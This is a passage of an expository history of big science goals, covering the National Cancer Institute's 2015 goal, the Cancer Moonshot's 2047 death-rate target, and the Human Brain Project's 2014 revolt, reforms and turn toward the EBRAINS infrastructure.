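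Those figures imply that the stock of papers had doubled about every nine years. At that pace there would be roughly two and a half times as many by 2015, a large increase but far smaller than the penny's. The bigger problem is that papers are a proxy indicator. The death rate rose for twenty years and then fell slightly while the number of papers grew more than elevenfold. Von Eschenbach had no evidence that reductions in deaths would start to keep pace with the growth in publications.

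Robert Cook-Deegan, a science historian who had run a national advisory board on cancer policy, told The Cancer Letter that he liked the spirit of the goal but doubted its basis. He thought ambitious challenges had worked when they extended existing technology, as in computing or genome sequencing. He said nobody knew whether solving cancer was a matter of science or technology, and that it was probably only partly a matter of either. He predicted "regret in 2016" and argued that broken promises damage a field's credibility and therefore its political influence.

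By August 2003 von Eschenbach was describing the goal more cautiously. In the National Cancer Institute's *Eliminating Suffering and Death from Cancer by 2015* (2003), he wrote that it "is not a promise" but a call to do what was possible. He proposed seven initiatives, including shared data systems, a national tissue bank and a better-organised system of clinical trials, to remove obstacles that slowed everyone down. Most were reasonable projects, but none depended on the 2015 deadline.

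Politicians took the 2015 date literally. In 2005 Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the subcommittee that wrote NIH's budget, asked what it would cost to reach the goal by 2010 instead. Von Eschenbach answered that about $600 million more a year would pay for advanced technology, 15 new cancer centres and a larger clinical research system. Specter asked whether the money would move the date forward by five years. Von Eschenbach said it would "accelerate the pace of progress and close that gap", and Specter thanked him for being specific. The Cancer Letter's *Alliteration And Prayer Were Andrew von Eschenbach’s Tools For Making Progress Possible* (2006) reproduces the exchange. *Money Would Speed Progress, NCI Says, But Backs Off Meeting 2015 Goal* (Goldberg, 2005) reports that NCI then asked for another $4.2 billion in its written plan but backed away from the 2010 date.

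Von Eschenbach hoped to raise the share of patients who survived cancer from two in three to all of them. His goal again used survival to measure progress, with the faults that Bailar and Smith had described. A patient who dies of cancer in the sixth year also counts as a five-year survivor. The other half of the goal concerned suffering, for which there was no measure.

The 2015 goal influenced where money went. NCI launched a Cancer Nanotechnology Plan in 2004 to help meet it, with $144 million for the first five years, according to the history *Nano-Bio-Genesis*. By March 2006 the institute had a strategic plan with 50 steps to 2015, but its director, von Eschenbach, was about to move to the Food and Drug Administration. In *As Von Eschenbach Prepares For New Assignment, 2015 Goal Faces Uncertainty*, Goldberg and Goldberg (2006) asked what would become of the goal. Von Eschenbach was by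 then telling people that only the timing was in question.

Cancer killed about 596,000 Americans in 2015. A year later, von Eschenbach told the news site MedPage Today that announcing the goal had been the biggest mistake of his life (*Andrew von Eschenbach and the Cancer Cure*, 2016, a reposted interview). He still thought the idea was right and blamed the way he had presented it. But the goal itself was also flawed, because it set a date for an outcome that no known method could produce.

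### Ten years of progress in five

In January 2016 President Barack Obama put Vice President Joe Biden, whose son Beau had died of brain cancer the year before, in charge of a national Cancer Moonshot. Biden's team did not promise a cure. They wanted to fit a decade's worth of progress into five years, which, as NAACCR's *Winning the War on Cancer Imperceptibly* pointed out, makes a less catchy headline. (NAACCR is the association of North American cancer registries.)

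NCI set up a Blue Ribbon Panel of scientists, doctors, patient advocates and people from industry to find research that extra money could speed up. In September 2016 the panel made ten recommendations:

- a network through which patients could contribute data about their tumours
- a network for trials of immunotherapy, which uses the immune system to attack cancer
- research on why tumours become resistant to drugs
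- a national system for sharing cancer data
- research on the fused genes behind many childhood cancers
- better control of symptoms and side effects
- wider use of proven methods of prevention and screening
- analysis of stored tissue from past patients
- atlases showing how tumours develop
- new laboratory technologies

That December, Congress provided $1.8 billion over seven years in the 21st Century Cures Act. This averages about $257 million a year, or roughly 5 percent of NCI's existing spending. By February 2022 the money was supporting more than 70 research consortia and 240 projects, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI starts to unpack Biden’s Moonshot 2.0 goal* (2022).

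The panel's list was far easier to check than the Moonshot's stated aim. Anyone can see whether a tumour atlas exists and whether researchers use it. But no number of atlases equals a decade of progress, and the Moonshot had no agreed unit for measuring progress. To tell whether research was going twice as fast, people would also need to know its normal speed. Discoveries arrive too irregularly, and differ too much in importance, for anyone to establish one.

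The death rate is the obvious measure of progress. It fell by 1.4 percent a year between 2000 and 2015, so a decade of ordinary progress would be a fall of about 13 percent. Achieving that in five years would require a fall of about 2.8 percent a year. From 2016 to 2019 the rate fell by 2.3 percent a year. Five years at that pace would produce a fall of 11 percent, which would have taken just over eight years at the earlier pace, so by this measure the Moonshot nearly succeeded.

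The Moonshot cannot have contributed much to the improvement, though. Congress voted the money at the very end of 2016, and new research projects take years to produce a treatment, let alone to prevent enough deaths to show up in national statistics. Most of the speed-up came from lung cancer. "A decade of progress in five years" could be measured, but the result after five years would mostly reflect work done before the programme began. The phrase was useful for explaining why researchers should share data and move faster, and it would be unfair to read much more into it.

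### Half by 2047

As president, Biden relaunched the Moonshot on 2 February 2022 with a numerical outcome target. In the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Sets Goal of Reducing Cancer Death Rate*, his administration set a goal of cutting "today's age-adjusted death rate from cancer by at least 50 percent" over 25 years. It also promised to improve the experience of patients and their families, but set no numerical target for this.

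The mortality goal was much better specified than its predecessors. Ned Sharpless, then NCI's director, gave the baseline as 146 deaths per 100,000 people, which made the target 73. He favoured the death rate for the reason Bailar and Smith gave in 1986. Sharpless told the advisory board that the goal was bold but "very achievable", because the death rate had been falling since the 1990s.

In April 2023, Meredith Shiels and her fellow NCI epidemiologists published *Opportunities for Achieving the Cancer Moonshot Goal of a 50% Reduction*. They used national death records and data from NCI's cancer registries for 2000 to 2019 to estimate how fast death rates were changing. Assuming the latest trend would continue, they projected that the overall cancer death rate would fall by 44 percent by 2047, just short of the 50 percent target.

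They also looked closely at the six cancers that together cause 57 percent of cancer deaths. The National Cancer Institute's *NCI study outlines opportunities to achieve President Biden’s Cancer Moonshot goal* gives the most recent trends:

| Cancer | Yearly change in death rate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | −4.7% | 2014–2019 |
| Colorectal | −2.0% | 2010–2019 |
| Breast | −1.2% | 2013–2019 |
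| Prostate | −0.6% | 2013–2019 |
| Liver | −0.5% | 2016–2019 |
| Pancreatic | +0.2% | 2006–2019 |

For four of these cancers, Shiels and her colleagues named effective methods that more people could use. Less smoking would prevent lung cancer, and more colonoscopies would prevent colorectal cancer or catch it early. Hormone therapy can both prevent and treat breast cancer. Finding and treating hepatitis B and C infections lowers the risk of liver cancer. Prostate and pancreatic cancer need new strategies, as do liver cancers that hepatitis treatment can't prevent. Monica Bertagnolli, who had succeeded Sharpless, argued that the country could not reach the 50 percent target without giving poorer and minority patients better access to existing methods.

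### What the arithmetic shows

If a death rate falls by 2.3 percent a year, each year's rate is 97.7 percent of the previous year's. After 25 years, the rate is 0.977^25, or about 0.56, of its starting value, a total fall of about 44 percent. The table shows the same calculation for other annual declines, starting from Sharpless's figure of 146.

| Yearly fall | Where the figure comes from | Total fall after 25 years | Deaths per 100,000 at the end | Years needed to halve |
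|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | Trend from 2000 to 2015 | 30% | 103 | 49 |
| 2.3% | Trend from 2016 to 2019 | 44% | 82 | 30 |
| 2.7% | Needed to meet the goal | 50% | 73 | 25 |

The year-2000 goal required the cancer death rate, which was still rising, to fall by 4.5 percent a year. The 2022 goal was to cut the rate by at least half in 25 years, which required a decline only slightly faster than the one the country had already reached. Without any acceleration, the rate would halve in about 30 years.

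This makes the target realistic but a poor test of the Moonshot. If the death rate does reach 73 in 2047, the programme could reasonably claim credit for the last 9 deaths per 100,000 of the decline, and only if the 2.3 percent trend was the right forecast. That trend rests on four years of data. If the decline had returned to its slower pace of 2000 to 2015, the rate would have fallen by 30 percent, and the Moonshot could claim 20 percentage points of the halving instead of 6. These two forecasts of what would have happened without the Moonshot differ by 14 percentage points, more than twice the 6-point improvement on the recent trend needed to meet the goal.

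Biden's officials could fairly answer that the existing trend came from earlier research and public health work, and that sustaining it requires more of both. For example, lung cancer caused nearly a quarter of cancer deaths in 2019, and its fast decline raised the average rate of decline. If lung cancer deaths keep falling by 4.7 percent a year and other cancer deaths by about 1.6 percent, the combined rate starts at roughly the current 2.3 percent but slows as lung cancer becomes a smaller part of the total. Cancer deaths would then fall by about 41 percent over 25 years. Rising obesity could slow the decline further. In their commentary on the study, Bertagnolli and her co-authors named obesity as a risk factor for more than a dozen cancers, according to AACR (2023).

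A better test of the Moonshot would follow the individual steps. Researchers know from trials roughly how many deaths colonoscopy prevents, so if a programme persuades a million more people to have one, they can estimate the lives saved without waiting until 2047. They would still need to know how many of those people would have had one anyway, which they could find out by introducing the programme in some places before others. NCI's planners did part of this in 1985, when they gave each step its own numerical target. The targets were far too optimistic, but they made it possible to see which assumptions had failed.

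### The Moonshot after January 2025

The White House published a closing report on the Moonshot in January 2025, in the last days of Biden's term. It listed more than 125 government actions and commitments from more than 250 companies, charities and universities. White House officials also credited the programme with nearly 8 million cancer screenings, of which almost 400,000 had abnormal results, and with $4 billion more for NCI over four years. The screenings are the most informative of these figures, since screening for some cancers saves lives, but the officials did not estimate how many deaths the extra tests had prevented. The programme was only three years into a 25-year target, so it was too early to report the outcome.

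The White House effort ended with Biden's presidency. Its dedicated research funding from the Cures Act had already run out in fiscal 2023, and Congress did not renew it. President Donald Trump's administration then proposed cutting NCI's budget from $7.2 billion to about $4.5 billion for fiscal 2026. Congress instead appropriated about $7.35 billion in early 2026, slightly more than the year before.

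The total doesn't show how NCI's spending has changed. In 2025 the administration told the NIH to pay for more of its multi-year grants in full at the start, which leaves less money for new ones. For the rest of that fiscal year, NCI could promise funding only to applications that reviewers ranked in the top 4 percent, compared with 9 percent for established scientists in early 2022. In 2026 The Cancer Letter reported that Anthony Letai, NCI's director since autumn 2025, disputed the pessimistic view and gave assurances that money was flowing and the country's cancer research infrastructure was sturdy. Both accounts can be true, since an institute can spend a near-record budget on fewer new projects.

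None of this will show in the death rate for years. The 2047 target formally remains in place, and the rate may well keep falling towards it even without a Moonshot.

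## The Human Brain Project's promises and the scientists' revolt of 2014

Cancer programmes could at least track the death rate, but the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in October 2013, had no comparable measure of progress. Its best-known aim was to simulate a human brain on a supercomputer, and neuroscientists disagreed about whether this was possible and what they would learn from it. Nine months after the launch, well over a hundred of them threatened to boycott the project, and hundreds more soon joined them.

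### A contest for a billion euros

The project won its funding in a competition that was as much about industry as science. In 2009 officials at the European Commission, the EU's executive, worried that Europe was falling further behind the United States in computing and digital services, so they began to design a competition for Flagships, ten-year research programmes of about a billion euros each, meant to put Europe ahead in future technologies. In Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, Christoph Ebell, who later became the project's executive director, said politicians had wanted to help European industry catch up.

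The Commission published its call for proposals in July 2010 and chose six finalists to develop their plans, according to EPFL's *HBP Summit Showcases Successes of Year One*. (EPFL is the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, which coordinated the Human Brain Project.) In January 2013, after 25 experts had evaluated the finalists, the Commission announced two winners, the Human Brain Project and a programme on graphene, a form of carbon.

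The Commission never named the experts because, it said, publicity might harm their personal and professional lives. At least one was a neuroscientist, but most came from other fields. Scientific American concluded that the funders had probably looked less closely at whether the science was feasible than at the economic and political payoff. The contest also rewarded exaggeration. Ebell described meetings in which someone would ask for a more exciting version of the text, and then everyone, including the scientists, would start repeating the bigger promise.

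The Commission would fund only about half of the billion-euro Human Brain Project, according to *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* by the neuroscientists Frégnac and Laurent (2014). The Commission would pay for the core project, with a start-up grant of €54 million followed by about €430 million from its main research budget. The other half had to come from partnering projects. Scientists who wanted to run one had to win a grant from a national, regional or private funder, and then persuade the Human Brain Project's managers to accept the work. Frégnac and Laurent called this half of the budget "entirely hypothetical".

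Even the core money came in instalments. A framework agreement between the Commission and the participating institutions set out a ten-year plan and most of the contractual conditions, but it had no budget of its own. Separate grants released the money for a few years at a time. The Human Brain Project (2015) showed national funders this schedule:

| Grant | Start | Planned Commission money (€ million) |
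|---|---|---|
| Ramp-up phase | October 2013 | 54 |
| First operational grant | April 2016 | 89 |
| Second | April 2018 | 88 |
| Third | October 2020 | 150 |
| Fourth | October 2023 | 100 |
| Total | | 481 |

More than half of the planned money was due only from October 2020 onwards, so the Commission had several chances to change course. Its contribution depended on the available budget, the quality of the proposals and the project's performance, and reviewers had to judge criteria such as scientific excellence and impact. These were not quite go/no-go reviews, because nobody had specified a result that the project had to produce by April 2016 to keep its funding.

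### From a piece of rat brain to a human one

Henry Markram, the neuroscientist behind the winning proposal, had made his name as an experimenter. In 1994 he became the first person to attach microscopic pipettes to two living neurons at once and measure the signals passing between them. He later grew frustrated that tens of thousands of neuroscience papers a year seemed to do little to help anyone understand or treat the brain. His son's autism also motivated him. He told *The Guardian* that he wanted to step inside a simulation of his son's brain and see the world as his son did.

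In 2005 Markram founded the Blue Brain Project at EPFL to simulate a column of rat cortex, a group of neurons that many neuroscientists regard as a working unit, on an IBM supercomputer. His team built the simulation from the bottom up, starting with measurements of individual cells, mostly from slices of rodent brain in a dish. They turned these measurements into equations and connected the resulting virtual neurons into a network whose electrical activity they could watch. When the Commission chose his much larger proposal in 2013, Markram had not yet published a comprehensive, peer-reviewed account of Blue Brain's findings.

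He had already told the public in a 2009 TED talk that his mission was to build "a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain", as Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* recounts. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, and he suggested that the model might even be conscious. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. Elsewhere he spoke of discovering drugs by simulation, replacing some animal experiments, understanding Alzheimer's disease better and building robots with cognitive skills.

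The consortium's formal documents were more modest. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, a report for the Commission by Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024), quotes the goal from the original grant proposal: "to build an integrated ICT [information and communication technology] infrastructure" that would help researchers around the world to study the brain "and ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". An earlier summary from 2012, reprinted in the project's *HBP pioneering digital neuroscience*, was even more modest. It said the project would "lay the technical foundations" for a new kind of computer-based brain research and so encourage a community effort towards understanding the brain, finding treatments and building brain-like computers.

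Neither sentence contains a promise to simulate a whole human brain within ten years. The infrastructure was close to a specified deliverable, but the emulation was to come "ultimately", with no date or test. EPFL's account of the first year still described a simulation on the scale of the human brain as the project's ultimate goal.

In *How Blue is the Sky?* (2021), Yves Frégnac wrote that Markram and the physicist Karlheinz Meier strengthened the computing side of the proposal in the final stage of the contest. This made tactical sense, because the Flagships belonged to the Commission's computing programme, which had mostly funded computer scientists and roboticists. It also meant that people could support the same project for different reasons. A politician might want a European brain on a computer, an engineer new kinds of chip, and a neuroscientist a way to study how people think.

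Frégnac and Laurent admitted that they had themselves joined without believing everything the organisers promised, and had expected everyone to work out the details together. A vague goal has the advantage of attracting more participants. More than 240 laboratories initially expected to take part, and many would probably have stayed away if the goal had been precise. But when the project's leaders had to divide the money, the goal was too vague to settle which research belonged in the project, so whoever controlled the budget could decide.

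### Three executives and a new plan

Markram, Meier and the neuroscientist Richard Frackowiak formed the project's executive committee, and two of them were on the EPFL faculty. The project's mediators later found that Markram and two other scientists had controlled the board of directors and, through it, the distribution of money among 112 institutions. Several board members had voted funds to their own projects. Markram also sat on all the boards that were supposed to advise him. The arrangement resembled the one Norton Zinder's committee had found in the American virus programme forty years earlier, where contractors sat on the panels that reviewed their own contracts.

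Frégnac and Laurent asked why the Commission, which closely supervises even grants of a few tens of thousands of euros, had given so much power to so few people. They pointed out that the graphene Flagship had put the leaders of all its subprojects on its executive board and caused little controversy.

The ramp-up phase was meant to last two and a half years, but the leaders began planning the next phase in January 2014, three months after the launch. That spring they revealed a plan with far less experimental neuroscience. They would drop research on monkeys and other non-human primates. The remaining experiments would mostly be human brain imaging and work on brain atlases, which catalogue features such as cell types and gene activity without testing what they do. The leaders would also dissolve the subproject on cognitive neuroscience, which studied how the brain makes decisions and controls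 emotion.

Stanislas Dehaene, the French neuroscientist who led that subproject, withdrew from the next phase on 30 May. In Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan*, he complained about bureaucracy and a lack of "transparent democratic reviewing", and said he saw no need to rewrite a project only months after it had begun. According to Frégnac and Laurent, all 18 of the subproject's principal investigators resigned, but the protesters described this as the removal of 18 laboratories.

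The executives' position was defensible, since a consortium that has promised computing infrastructure may reasonably spend its limited money on it. In a statement in New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*, the project's members said that it was "not a funding mechanism" and could not include all worthy work. But cognitive neuroscientists were among the infrastructure's intended users, and its builders needed to know what they wanted from it. Alexandre Pouget, a computational neuroscientist in Geneva, complained in *Boycott threat is headache for human brain project* (2014) that the organisers had promoted the project as a huge push to understand the brain, and that what remained was "just a technology project". The grant proposal may have made this clearer than the organisers' promotion did.

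### The open letter

Pouget and Zachary Mainen, a neuroscientist in Lisbon, wrote the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), which reached the Commission on 7 July 2014. It declared that the project was "not on course" and urged the Commission to examine both its science and its management before renewing it. Nature counted 154 signatories that day, and the published list has 156 names. Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014) reported 517 signatories three days later, and by early September there were more than 750.

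The signatories mostly asked for a better review. The Commission had already scheduled one, and they set out seven conditions for it:

- The reviewers should represent the range of approaches within neuroscience.
- The Commission should publish their names, procedures and conclusions.
- None of them should have helped to develop, promote or run the project, and they should disclose any significant ties to it.
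- They should check the project against the Flagship scheme's own criteria, including openness and sound management.
- They should have the power to make binding recommendations, including how to divide money among the subprojects.
- They should set up a process for choosing partnering projects that was independent of the core project's administration.
- At least one of them should stay on as the core of an external steering committee, and take no money from the project.

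If the Commission could not arrange this, the signatories wanted the Commission and the member states to move all of the project's money into broad neuroscience funding, preferably through the European Research Council, which funds research that scientists propose themselves. If the Commission refused that as well, they pledged not to apply for partnering projects and to urge their colleagues not to either.

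The pledge was a serious threat because half of the Flagship's planned €100 million a year depended on researchers applying for grants. The Commission could fund the core project by itself, but it couldn't make them apply. Losing data might have hurt the project more than losing money, because its leaders had just decided to do fewer experiments of their own and so relied on other people's measurements. Frégnac and Laurent warned that a boycott could leave the planned databases empty. The signatories gave up little, since they could still apply for ordinary national grants.

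The critics had a stake in the dispute, because the money they wanted to redirect would have gone to laboratories like theirs. Some neuroscientists had feared from the start that the Flagship would draw funds away from basic research. Markram suggested that a few critics were sore losers, because the project had accepted around 5 percent of the roughly 400 proposals it received in an open call. He also told Nature that the critics represented a minority view among participants and that complaints about transparency were "entirely groundless". But disappointment cannot explain the departure of Dehaene, who had led a subproject and did not sign the letter. Members of the project's own advisory boards acknowledged that secretive management had caused some of the tension.

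### Would a simulated brain explain anything?

The scientific dispute predated the letter, and even perfect management would not have resolved it. Critics argued that a large simulation is informative only if its builders have enough data to constrain it and a definite question to answer, and they thought the Human Brain Project had neither.

Most obviously, it lacked a wiring diagram, or connectome. To simulate a brain cell by cell, modellers need to know which neurons connect to which. Where they don't, they have to fill the gaps with statistical rules, for example that cells of one type connect to about a tenth of their neighbours. Just ten of the brain's 86 billion neurons have 90 possible one-way connections between them. If researchers know that nine of those connections exist, but not which nine, about 700 billion different circuits are possible.

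In Nautilus' *The Big Problem with Big Science Ventures*, Christof Koch, chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle, argued that more biological detail would not by itself give anyone an understanding of the human brain. He noted that neuroscientists lacked a complete model even of the nematode *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons.

Markram was betting that most of this variation would not matter. If all the statistically plausible circuits behave in roughly the same way, modellers can pick one and study it. That could be true for some properties of the brain, and a simulation is one way to find out. But modellers can't assume it for memory or thought, which may depend on exactly which cells are connected.

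The project also lacked a question to answer, which was arguably worse. Frégnac and Laurent wrote that the simulations had no formulated biological hypotheses to test. Edvard Moser, a Norwegian neuroscientist who signed the letter and won a Nobel Prize later that year, understood the plan as putting "tons of data" into a supercomputer and expecting a global understanding to follow. If a simulated piece of cortex produced waves of activity like those in a living brain, that would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the added detail was right. Frégnac later pointed out that much simpler models produce such waves too.

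Koch and a colleague, Michael Buice, proposed a test in 2015, modelled on Alan Turing's imitation game for machine intelligence. An expert would look at recordings of neural activity and try to tell which came from a brain and which from a simulation. Modellers would add a biological mechanism only if the expert could see the difference it made. This would have given the project something like a stopping rule, but Frégnac objected that different mechanisms can produce the same recording.

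A simulated neuron can fire exactly like a real one and still respond differently to a drug. In a simplified example, a real neuron receives 10 units of excitation and 4 of inhibition, a net input of 6, while a simulated neuron receives 6 units of excitation and no inhibition. Both fire identically. If a drug doubles the excitation, the real neuron's net input rises to 16 and the simulated one's to 12. A model that had matched the real neuron's firing would therefore wrongly predict the drug's effect, and predicting drug effects was one of the things Markram had promised. The problem is harder in practice because actual neurons combine their inputs in more complicated ways.

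*Brain in the Shell*, by the philosophers Haueis and Slaby, uses the project's own documents to describe its planners' method. The planners believed that earlier research had produced most of the data they needed, scattered across thousands of studies. They planned to collect these data, look for general principles of brain organisation, use those principles to predict what nobody had measured, build the predictions into models, and check the models against experiments. This is a respectable way to work, and predicting unmeasured connections would be very useful if the predictions were right. However, the 2014 plan would have left the project with few of the experimenters who could test them.

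Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, thought that the argument over simulation missed a larger problem. Neuroscientists could not yet say what a good theory of the brain would look like, he wrote in *The New York Times*, whereas physicists roughly know what they want from a unified theory. Marcus (2014), in *The Trouble With Brain Science*, compared what neuroscientists needed to the discovery of DNA's structure, which connected heredity to chemistry and gave researchers problems they could work on, such as sequencing genes. He thought brain scientists needed a similar link between the activity of neurons and the elements of thought. He made the same complaint about the American BRAIN Initiative, and thought that neither programme was spending enough on finding that link.

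### The comparison with the genome

Markram answered that every big science project had faced a rebellion. He told Science|Business that many people had called Einstein's general relativity wrong, and that biologists had feared the Human Genome Project would take money from other experiments. He said molecular biologists had since become the best-funded scientists in the world. He also argued that Europe was spending an estimated €1 billion a year on neuroscience without a common platform to combine the results.

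He was right that a revolt does not show that a project is bad. Scientists resisted the genome project, and it did not ruin biology. But they also resist bad projects, so past revolts don't show which kind the Human Brain Project was. Frégnac and Laurent made the stronger argument when they replied that the genome project had well-defined goals and that the obstacles to reaching them were mostly technological. The sequencers could tell how close they were to finishing by counting letters. Markram's team could count the neurons in a simulation, but a higher count would not mean they understood the brain better.

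Frackowiak instead compared the project to the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, calling it "a CERN for the brain" in *New Scientist* in July 2014. Frégnac and Laurent objected that physicists built CERN around large shared instruments that collect experimental data and test carefully constructed hypotheses. The analogy does suit the shared computers, data and software in the grant proposal, which many laboratories might well want, but it fits the simulated brain in Markram's talks much less well.

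Meier told Nature that his computing section was happy, and suggested that biologists might be less used to projects of this size than physicists were. That may be part of the reason. His section also had a clearer job, because engineers can measure whether a new chip is faster or uses less energy. In addition, nobody was proposing to close his section.

Frégnac and Laurent saw three options. The project's leaders could remove neuroscience from the project and rename it, or the Commission could split the neuroscience from the technology and fund each separately. The third option, which they thought the hardest, was to restore the experiments and reform the management to regain neuroscientists' trust. The project's board chose something close to the third.

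### Two reviews and the end of the executive committee

In September 2014 Philippe Gillet became president of the project's board of directors, and that autumn the board set up a mediation between the project and its critics. Research Professional News reported that the Commission had requested it, but Pipa and colleagues, writing for the Commission, credit the project's own board, and the same account appears in the project's slides from 2015. The mediator was Wolfgang Marquardt, the director of the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, and his committee had 27 members from inside and outside the project. The critics ended up with little to complain about, though they might have worried about his independence because Jülich ran one of the project's supercomputers.

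The Commission's review came first, in January 2015, when 19 experts spent three days in Brussels examining the project's first year. They praised its ambition and expected its computing tools to change how people did neuroscience, according to Horizon 2020 Projects' *Commission introduces changes to HBP*. The Commission then told the project to engineer its platforms rigorously and attract many users, to connect its modelling more closely with experiments, and to organise itself better. It also called research on cognition fundamental, which went against the plan that had started the revolt.

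On 26 February the board voted to disband the three-person executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015). The Commission's reviewers published their summary in early March. They called for decision-making that was "simple, fair, and transparent" and warned the project to "avoid at all costs creating unrealistic expectations", according to Grant's *Human Brain Project Reviewed*. They gave the project until June to make changes. Pouget said the reviewers had made exactly the critics' points. The project later told national funders that the review had been positive and had rated it as good. This account was selective, though the reviewers had praised much of the first year's work.

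The reviewers stayed anonymous despite the open letter. Their summary was also vague about how to fix the project's management. Medical Xpress' *Human Brain Project review panel recommends reforms* (2015) noted that they had left this to the mediators.

Marquardt's committee published its 53-page report later that month. (Pipa and colleagues date it to March 2014, four months before the letter that prompted it.) All but two members agreed with the critics on almost every point. The committee described the conflicts of interest in detail and recommended transferring the project's management to a new, independent organisation. It also thought that the promises about understanding the brain and curing its diseases had damaged the project's scientific credibility. Robert Cook-Deegan had predicted the same effect when the National Cancer Institute promised to end death from cancer by 2015.

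The mediators' main scientific recommendation was that the project choose concrete long-term objectives it could achieve in the time it had, and concentrate on fewer activities. They wanted it to develop complementary models at several scales, instead of relying on a single one, along with computing platforms that people could test. Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) described this as breaking the simulation into smaller, better-defined computing problems. The mediators also wanted the project to bring back cognitive and systems neuroscience, set aside some of its budget for open calls, and state its purpose clearly and honestly.

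Most of this amounted to replacing an open-ended goal with specified deliverables. But parts of the advice conflicted, because adding cognitive neuroscience and opening the budget to newcomers would make it harder for the project to do fewer things. Research Professional News reported that the mediators themselves warned of financial pressure from the project's widening scientific goals, reduced EU funding and national agencies' reluctance to take part.

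The board accepted the report in March. That summer the project called for proposals in cognitive and systems neuroscience and chose four projects worth €8 million in total, about 9 percent of its next grant of €89 million. A 22-member board replaced the executive committee. Ebell said that every group, including Markram's, would have to reapply for funding every two years. Markram stopped attending internal meetings and sent a representative instead, and the project's management told him not to speak to the press.

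Some critics thought the Commission deserved more of the blame. Andreas Herz, a neuroscientist in Munich who sat on the mediation committee, told Scientific American that the real problem was the way the EU made decisions. Peter Dayan of University College London, another member, could not remember a project of this size being run so badly. The Commission had chosen the winner in secret and approved the management structure, whose faults it began to mention only after the open letter. Thomas Skordas, who headed the Flagships programme, had told Nature in July 2014 that the Commission monitored its projects closely and could intervene when necessary. It may have been able to, but neuroscientists had to press it to act.

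Mainen said in Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* (2015) that things had gone in the right direction but might not go far enough, since nobody yet knew how the new board would act or which scientific recommendations it would follow. *Troubled billion-euro brain project secures another 3 years' funding* (2015) reported that the Commission signed an agreement on 30 October 2015 to keep funding the project after its ramp-up phase. The member states were supposed to supply about $570 million of the total budget, but few had committed anything.

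## The Human Brain Project's turn from simulating a brain to building infrastructure

After the mediation of 2015, the Human Brain Project stopped presenting a simulated human brain as its purpose and concentrated on shared tools for studying the brain. Formally, this was a small change, since the grant proposal had always put the infrastructure first. The leadership changed more, moving from EPFL in Lausanne to the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, where the neuroscientist Katrin Amunts became the project's scientific director in 2016. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a reprint of a Nature report from August 2023, describes several more changes in senior management before 2020.

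The new managers wanted engineers to stop building tools in isolation from the scientists who would use them. They set up co-design projects, in which scientists and engineers worked out a tool's specification together until it was detailed enough to build from. For example, a neuroscientist might ask for "a simulator of vision", but an engineer needs to know how many neurons it must hold, how fast it must run and what recordings it must accept.

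One co-design project dealt with how the brain uses sight to guide movement. Pipa and colleagues, the expert panel that assessed the Human Brain Project for the Commission in 2024, thought this work connected basic science with technology far better than the Human Brain Project's earlier research on cognition had. That research had produced almost 150 papers but no major breakthroughs. The panel blamed the lack of breakthroughs mainly on the researchers' failure to use the rest of the Human Brain Project's resources.

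### From six platforms to EBRAINS

In 2016 the project opened six online platforms, for brain data, simulation, supercomputing, medical records, robotics and neuromorphic computers, whose design imitates neurons. The platforms were mostly unconnected at first. From 2018 a separate €50 million paid for interactive supercomputing and data storage from five national centres. In 2019 the project launched EBRAINS, a single digital research infrastructure that was to combine the platforms. It spent most of its last three years making their tools and data formats compatible, but had not finished when the project ended. Viktor Jirsa, a neuroscientist in Marseille who sat on the project's board, told Scientific American that the robotics work still had "zero link to the more clinically driven group".

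EBRAINS now offers more than 1,000 datasets, about 250 models and 160 software tools. One of the project's simulations, the Virtual Ageing Brain, gives an idea of how a researcher can combine them. Suppose someone wants to know why thinking declines faster in some healthy old people than in others:

1. The researcher starts with brain scans, including a type of MRI that traces the bundles of fibres between regions.
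2. An atlas divides each brain into regions, and software turns the fibres into a table showing how strongly each region connects to every other.
3. The researcher loads the table into a program called The Virtual Brain, which gives each region an equation for its overall activity and lets connected regions influence each other.
4. The researcher weakens the connections between the two halves of the brain, to imitate ageing, and runs the simulation again.
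5. The last step is to compare the simulated activity with recordings from real people of different ages.

Pipa and colleagues liked this model but wrote that more research must show what it adds to anyone's understanding of ageing.

Henry Markram had promised a cell-by-cell simulation. The Virtual Brain instead calculates the average behaviour of the neurons in each brain region, which takes far less computing power. Frégnac (2023), in *Flagship Afterthoughts*, objected that this throws away information. For example, every neuron in one group of 100 might fire ten times a second, while in another group of 100 half fire twenty times a second and half are silent. Both groups have the same average firing rate, so a model of averages treats them as the same, although the neurons that receive their signals might respond quite differently. The lost information probably matters less for tracking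 how a seizure spreads than for explaining a memory.

By 2023 the project's researchers had openly given up on a complete digital brain. Frégnac quotes their draft of a position paper, which called a full replica "neither achievable nor does it seem of clear practical use". The researchers distinguished such a replica from a "digital twin", a model fitted to one person's data for a particular purpose, such as planning an operation. The published version, *The coming decade of digital brain research* (Amunts, Axer and colleagues, 2024), described the project's original aim as a deeper understanding of the brain. That description leaves out the goal of simulating a human brain, which Markram had presented in his 2009 talk.

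It is unclear how many people use EBRAINS. The project counted 8,475 users from about 1,500 institutions by September 2023, and the Commission later reported more than 10,000. Pipa and colleagues call the 8,475 "returning users" in their summary, but later warn that the figures do not separate out people who logged in only once. The figures also do not show how many users came from outside the project. The human brain atlas had about 1,500 different users a month in 2024, which is probably a better guide to regular use.

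Some parts of the infrastructure attracted few users. The medical platform was meant to let researchers analyse patients' records without moving them, by sending the software to each hospital. This is a sensible way to protect privacy, but it was complicated to set up, and the panel found that use had remained limited. A smaller platform for recordings from electrodes inside the brain seemed to work better.

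### The brain atlas

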